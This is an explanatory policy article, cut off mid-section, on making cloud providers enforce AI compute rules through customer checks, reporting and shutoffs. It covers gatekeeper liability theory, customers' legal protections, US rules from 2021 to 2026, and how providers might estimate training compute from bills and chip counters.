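# Cloud Providers as Enforcers of AI Rules, and the Public-Law Limits on Them

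## What it means to enforce AI rules through cloud providers

Enforcing AI rules through cloud providers means making the companies that rent out computing power monitor the customers who build AI with it. A provider may have to confirm who a customer is, notice when that customer trains a large model, report it to the government, and refuse or cut off service. This is delegated enforcement, in which a private company carries out a government rule against its own customers because it has a legal duty to or would otherwise be liable. Banks already do this under anti-money-laundering laws, and telephone companies under interception laws. Researchers began to work out a detailed version for AI in 2023. The main legal difficulty is that most limits on searching and penalising people bind governments, and here a company does both.

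### What a provider rents out

A cloud provider runs data centres, which are large buildings full of computers with power, cooling and network links, and rents out the computers over the internet. In the most basic kind of service, which US rules call infrastructure as a service (IaaS), customers get raw computing resources and run their own software on them. The provider maintains the building and the hardware, while the customer largely decides what to run.

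A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The developer's software processes a very large body of text or other material and repeatedly adjusts the numbers that make up the model, often on thousands of chips for weeks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers of large systems needed chips in one place because the chips constantly exchange results, and that the leading models of the time were trained on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips.

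Few developers can build such a cluster alone. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030, which would require tens of millions of chips, about five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. A developer without that much money has to rent computing power or partner with a company that owns the machines.

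A hypothetical start-up, more ordinary in scale, rents 8,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, from one cloud provider for 60 days. Its engineers log in remotely. If the chips run day and night, the rental comes to 8,000 × 24 × 60, or 11.52 million chip-hours. The provider already knows this figure because it bills for the chip-hours. Whether that much computing crosses a legal threshold also depends on how many operations each chip performs in an hour.

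### Why regulators look to the provider

Developers of AI also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are hard to police. Anyone can copy an algorithm, for example. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power, or "compute", is easier to control. Outsiders can detect a large cluster of chips by its size and electricity use. Chips are physical, so a supplier can withhold them from a particular user. Engineers can measure what a chip does. And a few companies control the supply, from the machines that make the chips to the data centres that house them.

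The last of these holds for the cloud market, with some qualifications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67 per cent of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade magazine CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). That figure covers all cloud computing, though, and the trade in AI chips has drawn in newcomers. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out these chips, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in about two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX joined the ten largest providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026.

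Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also leading AI developers, which complicates the idea of a cloud provider as a neutral intermediary between developer and regulator. A company that trains models on its own machines has no outside provider to check on it, and a company that sells compute to competitors could hold records of their training runs. Heim and colleagues address the first problem by extending the duties to internal use, so that a technology company cannot escape them by not calling itself a customer.

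Cloud providers are also attractive as enforcers because they already have a relationship with the customer. They have a contract, a payment record and a running count of usage, and they can stop the service. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) emphasizes that a provider can end access to a rented chip at any moment, whereas a government relying on export controls can neither retrieve a chip nor control its use once it has left the country.

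Egan and Heim made the first detailed proposal to bring "know your customer" (KYC) rules into the cloud. In banking, these rules require banks to verify a customer's identity, and often its ownership and purpose, before and during service. Egan and Heim acknowledge that Microsoft and some AI researchers had already suggested something similar for AI, but they added a working design. A government would set a threshold in total computing operations, at first around the level of the largest models of the day. Any customer approaching it would have to show proof of incorporation, name its directors and beneficial owners (the people who really own or control it), and say in general terms what the computing was for. The provider would check these statements against official registers, watch for usage that did not fit the declared purpose, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile drawn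 up by the government. Possible warning signs included unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than the leading models normally took. The provider would also have to turn some customers away.

Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light at first, because the threshold would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. But training runs were doubling in size every six to twelve months, so they expected a fixed threshold to cover more customers each year and insisted on regular review. The scheme would not cover small specialised models, some of which already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

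### Four roles

Within months of Egan and Heim's proposal, the discussion widened from identity checks to other things a provider might do. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues described four roles for providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As securer, the provider protects the start-up's model and data from theft with guards, locked doors, up-to-date firmware, and firewalls. Most providers do this anyway. Heim and colleagues judged that such measures, if customers also took their own precautions, would probably hold off opportunistic attackers but not well-funded, persistent experts.

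As record keeper, the provider keeps orderly records of who used which machines and how much. Providers already have this information because they need it for billing and for managing their equipment. If the start-up's model later caused harm, investigators could use the records to trace it. In many cases the provider would hold the records until a government asked for them under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, though regulators might want automatic reports of very large training runs.

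As a verifier, the provider would check a customer's claims against the usage it can observe. If the start-up told a regulator that it was training several small models rather than one large one, the provider would compare that statement with its usage and report any mismatch. The paper envisages spot checks, similar to tax audits, for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

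As an enforcer, the provider can respond to a violation by closing the customer's account or taking a milder step, such as stopping one job, reducing the number of chips, slowing the customer down or imposing a fine. It could also withhold the 8,000 chips until the start-up proves that it has notified the government. Its grounds for acting may come from law enforcement agencies as well as its own checks. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers write AI safety conditions into their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a regulator.

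These roles affect the customer very differently. The start-up would gladly pay for protection against theft. Verification is close to a search, and enforcement is close to a penalty that could ruin a small company halfway through its only training run. The paper's case study was Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the roles do not depend on that order, and any later rule could include them.

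### When to punish a third party

Lawyers have a general theory of such arrangements. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when it is right to impose liability on people who could prevent a wrong but neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. He focused on people who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, and whom liability turns into "cops on the beat". An accountant, for example, can disrupt misconduct by refusing to approve false accounts.

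This approach appeals to governments because it deters wrongdoing cheaply, as Huang sets out in a University of Chicago dissertation. A state has to spend more on detection because it can't rely on catching a few wrongdoers and fining them enormously. A fine beyond what the offender owns has no further effect, and prison is expensive. A company that deals with the wrongdoer every day can often detect wrongdoing sooner and at lower cost.

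Kraakman did not think this was enough to justify conscripting a third party. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes his four criteria. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. The gatekeeper must lack sufficient reasons of its own to prevent the misconduct. It must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or who else the wrongdoer could turn to. Legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

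Cloud providers do fairly well on three of these. A start-up whose model caused a catastrophe could never pay for the damage, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield also reserve advance controls for cases where no one could compensate the victims afterwards. A provider that charges by the chip-hour loses revenue whenever it refuses a customer, so its private incentives to refuse are probably too weak. Detection looks affordable, at least for crude checks on billing data.

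Reliability is the one in doubt, because a developer turned away by one provider can try another, divide the work among several, rent abroad or buy chips. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, and they want providers to standardise and pool their reports so that nobody can hide a run by splitting it among providers. Each new cloud provider makes this coordination harder.

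Liability rules can also discourage providers from monitoring their customers, as two early internet cases in Zittrain's history show. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a defamatory newsletter because the court regarded it as a passive distributor. Four years later a court gave its competitor Prodigy the heavier responsibility of a publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996, but cloud providers would have a similar reason to know less about their customers if they were liable only for what they knew. Some already sell confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep a customer's data unreadable to the provider while the machine processes it.

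A duty to report also works differently from a duty to block. Huang considers a state that raises penalties but catches fewer offenders. A gatekeeper that must block offenders then has less to fear, since the state will seldom discover the ones it let through, so it may try less hard. For a gatekeeper that must report them, the effect could go either way, because harsher penalties make each report a stronger deterrent. A government that relies on providers to turn customers away must therefore keep looking for violators itself.

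Enforcing rules through service providers harms some innocent customers. Banks facing penalties for serving money launderers have dropped whole categories of risky clients. Huang points out that each bank gains by being slightly stricter than its competitors, since the criminals then go elsewhere. This can lead to more gatekeeping than society needs. A cloud provider would have much the same reason to refuse start-ups in doubtful cases if it faced a large fine for serving one it should have refused but no fine for turning away a legitimate one.

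### What the customer loses

Kraakman counted the costs to innocent parties, which protects them less than recognizing their rights would. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that traditional writing on gatekeepers treats the people subject to their control as sources of misconduct and pays little attention to those people's rights. She also cites the legal scholar Jody Freeman's observation that private gatekeepers are not agents of the state and do not work under the norms of public service.

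In the United States, public law, which includes constitutional and administrative law, binds the government. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by government agents. Due process entitles people to notice, a hearing and a fair decision before or soon after the government takes something away from them. Agencies must usually give reasons for their decisions, and courts can review them. A company normally owes its customer only what their contract and ordinary commercial law require. So if a legislature moves a search or a penalty from an agency to a company, the customer can lose these protections even though no one has repealed them. US courts sometimes attribute a private company's conduct to the government under the state action doctrine, but the customer must first persuade the court that the doctrine applies.

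*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how the shift happens through contracts. Regulators require firms to reserve a right to inspect the businesses they deal with, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns of "unaccountable authority" if they design it badly.

Personal privacy is less of a concern when the customers are large companies, but other concerns remain. Heim and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals and place fewer limits on data about companies. Companies can still claim due process and protection against unreasonable searches, however, and a start-up has little bargaining power in a market where three sellers take two-thirds of the spending. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield call for safeguards, including public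 consultation on rules, inspectors general and judicial review, but most of these would restrain the regulator, and a customer's immediate dispute may be with the provider.

Suppose that on day 20 the start-up loses access to its 8,000 chips. If a government agency had openly ordered the shutdown, the start-up could ask which rule it had broken, demand a hearing and go to court. If the provider cut off the same access because of an automated warning, under a clause allowing it to suspend service on suspicion, the start-up might get a form email.

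Four questions bring out the difference, and they apply equally to an identity check, a report or a refusal of service:

- **Who decides?** An official may judge that the start-up's run is suspicious, or an employee of the provider may, or a piece of software.
- **Who authorises?** A judge or agency may have to approve the step beforehand. The provider may also be free to act on its own.
- **Who is told?** The start-up can contest only what it knows about, and some reporting duties forbid the company to inform its customer.
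- **Who can review?** The start-up may be able to take the decision to a court or a regulator, or have nowhere to go except the provider's own complaints desk.

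## What governments have asked cloud providers to do

American rules for cloud providers began as a response to hacking. Foreign hackers had been renting servers from American providers, launching attacks from them and moving to new servers before investigators could get the records. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order also provided for restrictions on foreign customers, or whole countries, that had become a persistent source of attacks. It set no penalties, and providers would have no new duties until the Commerce Department issued a rule.

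President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the same department to propose a second duty, requiring US providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own technical test, a model met this description under the order if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, on a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second.

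The start-up with 8,000 H100s would have fallen well short of this threshold. According to Nvidia's published figures, an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed for 60 days, 8,000 of them would perform about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold, and real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed. The chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the total of 8.2 × 10²⁵ would still be below the threshold.

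### The 2024 proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, combined both assignments in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a proposal it published on 29 January 2024.

The proposal covered US companies that offer infrastructure as a service. BIS estimated that there were between 25 and 1,837 of them. The low figure includes the main providers, and the high one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably sell no cloud services. The definition was broad enough to include free trials, rented virtual servers and even proxy services, which have little to do with training AI. But a US provider's foreign subsidiaries did not count as US providers. Companies had argued in an earlier consultation that including them would exceed the 2021 order.

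Each provider would have had to set up a customer identification programme, a written procedure for finding out who its customers were. It would have had to collect at least the name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and login IP addresses of every prospective customer, including Americans, since a provider has to ask before it can tell who is foreign. It would then have had to verify the identities of only the foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner was anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 per cent of it.

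BIS largely let providers choose how to verify customers. They could use documents, other evidence or both, so long as they could form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The programme had to state when the provider would refuse an account, when it would allow access under extra monitoring while checks continued, and when it would close an account after the checks failed. It also had to describe some form of redress for legitimate customers who failed verification. Providers would keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used. Each year they would certify that the programme was up to date and report how often they had been unable to verify a foreign customer. A provider could apply for an exemption if its security practices against abuse were good enough.

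If the start-up were foreign and its documents did not satisfy the provider, one of the provider's employees would decide whether it got access to the chips. BIS could inspect the written programme and point out shortcomings, but the proposal made redress part of the provider's own procedure. Some commenters doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers.

The duty to report training runs was narrower. It applied when a provider had "knowledge" of a past or future transaction with a foreign person that could allow that person to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The provider would report the customer's identifying and payment details, the customer's internet addresses and the existence of the training run. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions for such a model in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and to update them as the technology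 changed. Under the proposal, identification programmes also had to cover how providers would notify customers about disclosure of their identifying information.

"Knowledge" is broader here than in ordinary speech and includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. An investigator may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts it knew or its wilful avoidance of facts. Suppose the start-up is foreign, orders 100,000 chips for six months and says it will use them to host a website. A provider that noticed how odd this was and chose not to ask could have "knowledge" of a training run it had never been told about. BIS went a little further in the enforcement provisions, under which failing to report a transaction the provider "should know" about was also a violation.

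Resellers rent capacity from a provider and rent it out again, so the provider may never deal with the final user. BIS proposed to treat American resellers as providers with the same duties. It lacked the same direct authority over foreign resellers, so it proposed to make the American companies supplying them supervise their compliance. An American provider could have done business only with foreign resellers that ran an adequate customer identification programme. It would have had to give BIS a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request, and pass on the reseller's reports of large training runs. If there was evidence that a reseller was not running its programme properly, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

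Separate "special measures" would have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict customers or countries by prohibiting cloud accounts or attaching conditions to them. The Secretary could have used these measures against a foreign country where a significant number of people obtained or resold American cloud services for cyberattacks, or against a particular foreign person with a pattern of doing so. The Secretary would first have had to investigate, consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. For an individual reseller, the Secretary would also have had to consider whether a milder step would be enough. The decision would have appeared in the Federal Register with its grounds and taken effect 30 days later.

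A customer hit by a special measure would therefore know that an official had made the decision, and roughly why. A customer refused at the identity check might lose the same access but would have no comparable public document. The proposal required official procedure only for rare, drastic decisions such as special measures, and let providers make the everyday ones.

Violations would have carried penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for most US sanctions. The Act allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum if that is greater, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the start-up's 11.52 million chip-hours would cost about $23 million. If the whole rental counted as one transaction, the provider's civil penalty could reach about $46 million.

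Comments closed on 29 April 2024. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and it is unclear whether it has formally withdrawn the proposal. The reporting duty lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. That revocation did not affect Order 13984, which Trump had signed, so the identity checks are still based on a presidential instruction.

### California's attempt

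California came close to imposing a similar duty, for American and foreign customers alike, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section covered anyone operating a computing cluster with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The bill initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. When a customer sought enough computing power to train one, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, source of payment and business purpose, and then assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years, give them to the state's Attorney General on request, and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly.

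Cluster operators would have faced fines that were modest by industry standards, up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### When renting a chip was not exporting it

Export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain destinations, have since become the main American instrument. For years they did not cover cloud services. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. BIS also took the view that no export occurred when a foreigner used a program on an American server but could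 not download it or receive its code.

This made sense while export controls mainly covered goods and code crossing borders, because a customer who logs in to a remote data centre receives the results of a computation while the chip stays where it is. But from October 2022 BIS tried to limit how much computing power Chinese companies could obtain, and a company can train a model about as well on rented chips as on its own.

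BIS dealt with part of the problem in November 2023. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips ended up. A Chinese cloud company could no longer fill a data centre in Singapore with these chips without a licence, but a Singaporean company could still fill the same data centre and rent it to Chinese customers.

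BIS later issued guidance reminding exporters that this requirement still applied. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*, exporters had to check where the immediate customer's ultimate parent had its headquarters, not just the customer's own address. The guidance temporarily allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using chips already in service.

Identity checks also became a condition of permission to sell certain chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review for sales of some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions an exporter had to meet. These conditions gave a policing role only to exporters that sought the easier review.

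### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment beforehand. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where other documents use "artificial intelligence", following another executive order.

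The rule's official aim was to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The release credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

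The new control, in section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to the chips and does not treat cloud access as an export. A company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing a significant volume of computing power to companies from a restricted group of countries. The group consists of Macau and the more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), including China, Iran and North Korea. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, and the data centre can be anywhere abroad.

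Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold for "significant" at more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. For an H100 that is about 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, so 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96) would exceed the threshold. They would fill about 95 ordinary eight-chip servers. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 334 of them would be enough.

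Order 14110 counted the total operations in a training run, so a provider had to know or guess how long the run would last. TPP measures capacity, so a customer who rents 758 H100s for an afternoon has the same TPP as one who rents them for a year. At full theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers, the 2026 rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, it would take more than four years to reach Order 14110's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The 2026 rule therefore reaches customers far below the frontier of AI development, and BIS's explanation covers running advanced models as well as training them. The start-up, which would not have been reported under Order 14110, rents about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the new limit. The 2026 rule would apply to it if its parent company were in Shenzhen and the chips were in Malaysia.

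Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centres", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot stay under it just by spreading a customer over several buildings. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest. BIS is less clear about whose computing power is added together, referring to "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in another. The difference would matter to a data centre with five unrelated Chinese customers renting 200 H100s each, because each is far below the limit but together they exceed it. Morrison Foerster regards the threshold and the method of aggregation as key points for companies to raise in their comments.

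The control continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later begins to provide a significant volume of computing to a Chinese company, the change of use can itself require a licence. BIS puts that duty on the data centre's owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer, even if the operator had nothing to do with the original export. This extends the rule from chips to cloud services while leaving much of the 2009 opinion in place. The rule also denies companies the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, so building a controlled chip into a foreign server does not avoid the rule.

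Data centres that already served such customers before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which may be worse than a fine for a business that must keep buying new chips. BIS will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese remote users were lawful. A provider that relied on the old opinions may therefore face legal risk over its past contracts as well as its future ones.

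The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. But they run on the same kinds of chips that train language models, so a provider relying on the exception has to know what its customer is using the chips for. Asking the customer may be the easiest way to find out, but a dishonest customer would lie.

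A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia with these chips more easily than a Malaysian company can, though the control on Chinese customers applies to both. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, or by putting companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

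The 2026 rule also formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

### Why a provider has to investigate

The 2024 proposal listed the facts a provider had to collect, while the 2026 rule relies much more on companies' fear of making a mistake. BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" and find out whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls a customer, directly or through an intermediary, but most of the pressure on them comes from the word "knowledge".

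BIS modelled its 2024 definition of "knowledge" on the one in its export regulations, so wilful ignorance counts against a company here too. Suppose a start-up is registered in Singapore and pays from a Singaporean bank, but its engineers log in mostly from Shenzhen and a Chinese company guarantees its debts. A provider that never asks who owns the start-up can hardly defend itself by saying it was told nothing. Asking may reveal a Chinese parent, in which case the provider cannot proceed without a licence. But a provider that ignores these signs may break the rules and have no good explanation for it.

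This partly solves the problem that the early internet cases exposed, where companies escaped liability by knowing as little as possible. But a provider that sees no warning signs may still have no "knowledge", and the rule gives it little reason to build tools that would detect more of them. A general duty of due diligence gives it more reason to do so, though how much more depends on what BIS accepts as sufficient.

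A chip exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will serve restricted customers above the threshold, so it has good reason to question the data centre before shipping. The data centre then has to question its customers, some of which will be resellers with customers of their own. BIS can prompt these private enquiries without processing any identity documents itself. It would learn about an individual customer mainly when somebody applied for a licence or an investigation began.

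The penalties make the threat credible. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a civil penalty can reach $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from taking part in exports at all, which could leave a cloud provider unable to buy the advanced chips its business depends on.

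This arrangement can disadvantage customers because the exporter or the data centre applies for the licence. A provider may decide that one Chinese-owned customer is not worth the paperwork, or that a start-up with a few Chinese investors is too hard to classify. The start-up then loses its chips without any official considering its case, and it may have no government decision to challenge, since BIS never ordered anyone to refuse it.

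### Proposals in Congress

The 2026 rule applies when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It does not appear to apply when a Chinese company rents chips that have never left a data centre in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would at least have required an identity check in that case.

The Remote Access Security Act would address the gap. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control a foreign person's remote access to controlled technology, including through a cloud service, where use of the technology poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Providers would then need a licence for the access itself in the cases BIS specified. The bill would leave the threshold and the required customer checks to later regulations.

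Two broader proposals from the autumn of 2026 concern cloud providers only indirectly. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to the Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and certain precursors and pause advanced AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Those duties would fall on the laboratories developing the models, but if the government blocked a training run on rented machines, it would probably rely on the cloud provider to make sure they stopped.

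## Detecting training runs from what a provider can see

A provider can only report or stop a training run it recognises. Heim and colleagues rank the information available to a provider by how close it comes to the customer's own work. Contracts and bills are the furthest away. Readings of power, network traffic and chip activity are closer, and providers already take many of them to maintain their equipment. The customer's code, data and model are the most private, and providers generally design their services so that their staff cannot look at them.

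### What contracts and bills show

A provider learns the customer's name, address, means of payment and perhaps a stated purpose from the contract, and internet addresses from login records. None of this describes the computation, and a dishonest customer can falsify much of it. The bill is more useful because it records which chips the customer had, how many, and for how long. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find these facts very difficult or impossible to alter.

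For the hypothetical start-up, the bill shows 8,000 H100s for 60 days. The provider also knows how the chips connect to each other, because it built the network. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that a request for tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network made it much more likely that the customer was planning large-scale training. Most customers rent so little that a provider can rule them out without looking further.

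The start-up could run up the same bill in other ways, though. It could train one large model or twenty small ones, use the chips for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests), simulate the weather, or leave half the chips idle while its engineers fix a bug. A bill shows how much computing the customer could have done, which sets an upper limit on any single run on those machines. If a customer divides its work among several providers, each sees only its own share.

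### From chip-hours to operations

Legal thresholds for training usually count arithmetic operations (FLOP), so someone has to convert chip-hours into operations:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its theoretical peak speed that a chip actually achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for results from one another. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, and an H100's peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The start-up's total is therefore:

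8,000 × 5,184,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × utilisation ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ × utilisation

The provider can get the first three numbers from its bill and Nvidia's specifications, but not utilisation, which determines whether the run crosses the EU threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it puts extra duties on the developer. This threshold is in force, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026), while the American threshold of 10²⁶ lapsed with Executive Order 14110.

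| Utilisation | Operations in 60 days | Against the EU's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| 24.4% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | On the line |
| 40% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| 50% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The provider could have told from the bill alone that the start-up was below the American order's threshold, because reaching 10²⁶ operations in 60 days at 40% utilisation would have taken about 49,000 chips. But it could not have told from the bill whether the start-up had crossed the European threshold, because that depends on whether utilisation was closer to 20% or 40%, and both are realistic.

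Utilisation can vary widely, even within a single project. At Nvidia, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) reviewed several of the company's own large clusters. They report in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that training averaged about 20% utilisation over two weeks, against the 35 to 50% they consider healthy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 13.7% for one later stage of training and 7.7% for another, which used much longer stretches of text. A provider that assumed 40% for every customer would sometimes be wrong by a factor of two or more.

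Asking the customer for its utilisation may not help much, even if the customer is honest. Only about a fifth of the workloads in Nvidia's review had a reported figure. The figure for one job on 288 chips was 54%, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet, but counters built into the chips measured 26%. The software had overcounted the model's operations because its formula did not suit the model's design. On the start-up's rental, 54% utilisation would mean 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the European threshold, while 26% would mean 1.05 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

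The counters let a provider measure utilisation without seeing customer code. Modern AI chips do most of their work in tensor cores, circuits that multiply large grids of numbers. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of clock cycles in which these circuits are busy by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. If the circuits are busy for half the cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilisation is about 40%. In controlled tests, after a correction for wasted work, this estimate came within two percentage points of the figure that software would calculate. Across 608 real training jobs, the two measures had a correlation of 0.78, which is strong but allows large errors on individual jobs. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software's figures, as with the job on 288 chips.

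Even a perfect utilisation reading doesn't settle how many operations a run performed. The counters give the same percentage whether a chip works on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, but an H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast. At 20% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, the start-up would perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as at 40% with 16-bit numbers. The counters also include operations that contribute nothing to the model, such as padding to fill out a grid of awkward size. Pedersen and colleagues found that padding typically added 2 to 3% on large grids of convenient size, and up to about 9%. This error is small, but a threshold rule needs to specify whether such operations count, because some runs will finish close to the threshold.

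The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models include a hardware-based approach in their annex on training compute. Developers can also estimate compute from the model's design. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses for a given piece of text) for each token, or word fragment, of training data. Two are for running the model forward to make a prediction, and four are for working backward to find how each parameter should change. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 27 trillion tokens of training text would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2.7 × 10¹³, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This would be a good check on the provider's estimate, but the provider doesn't know the number of parameters or the amount of text unless the customer discloses them.

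### Telling training from other work

A provider can look at how the machines behave over time to find out whether a customer is training a model, because a count of operations does not show what the operations were for.

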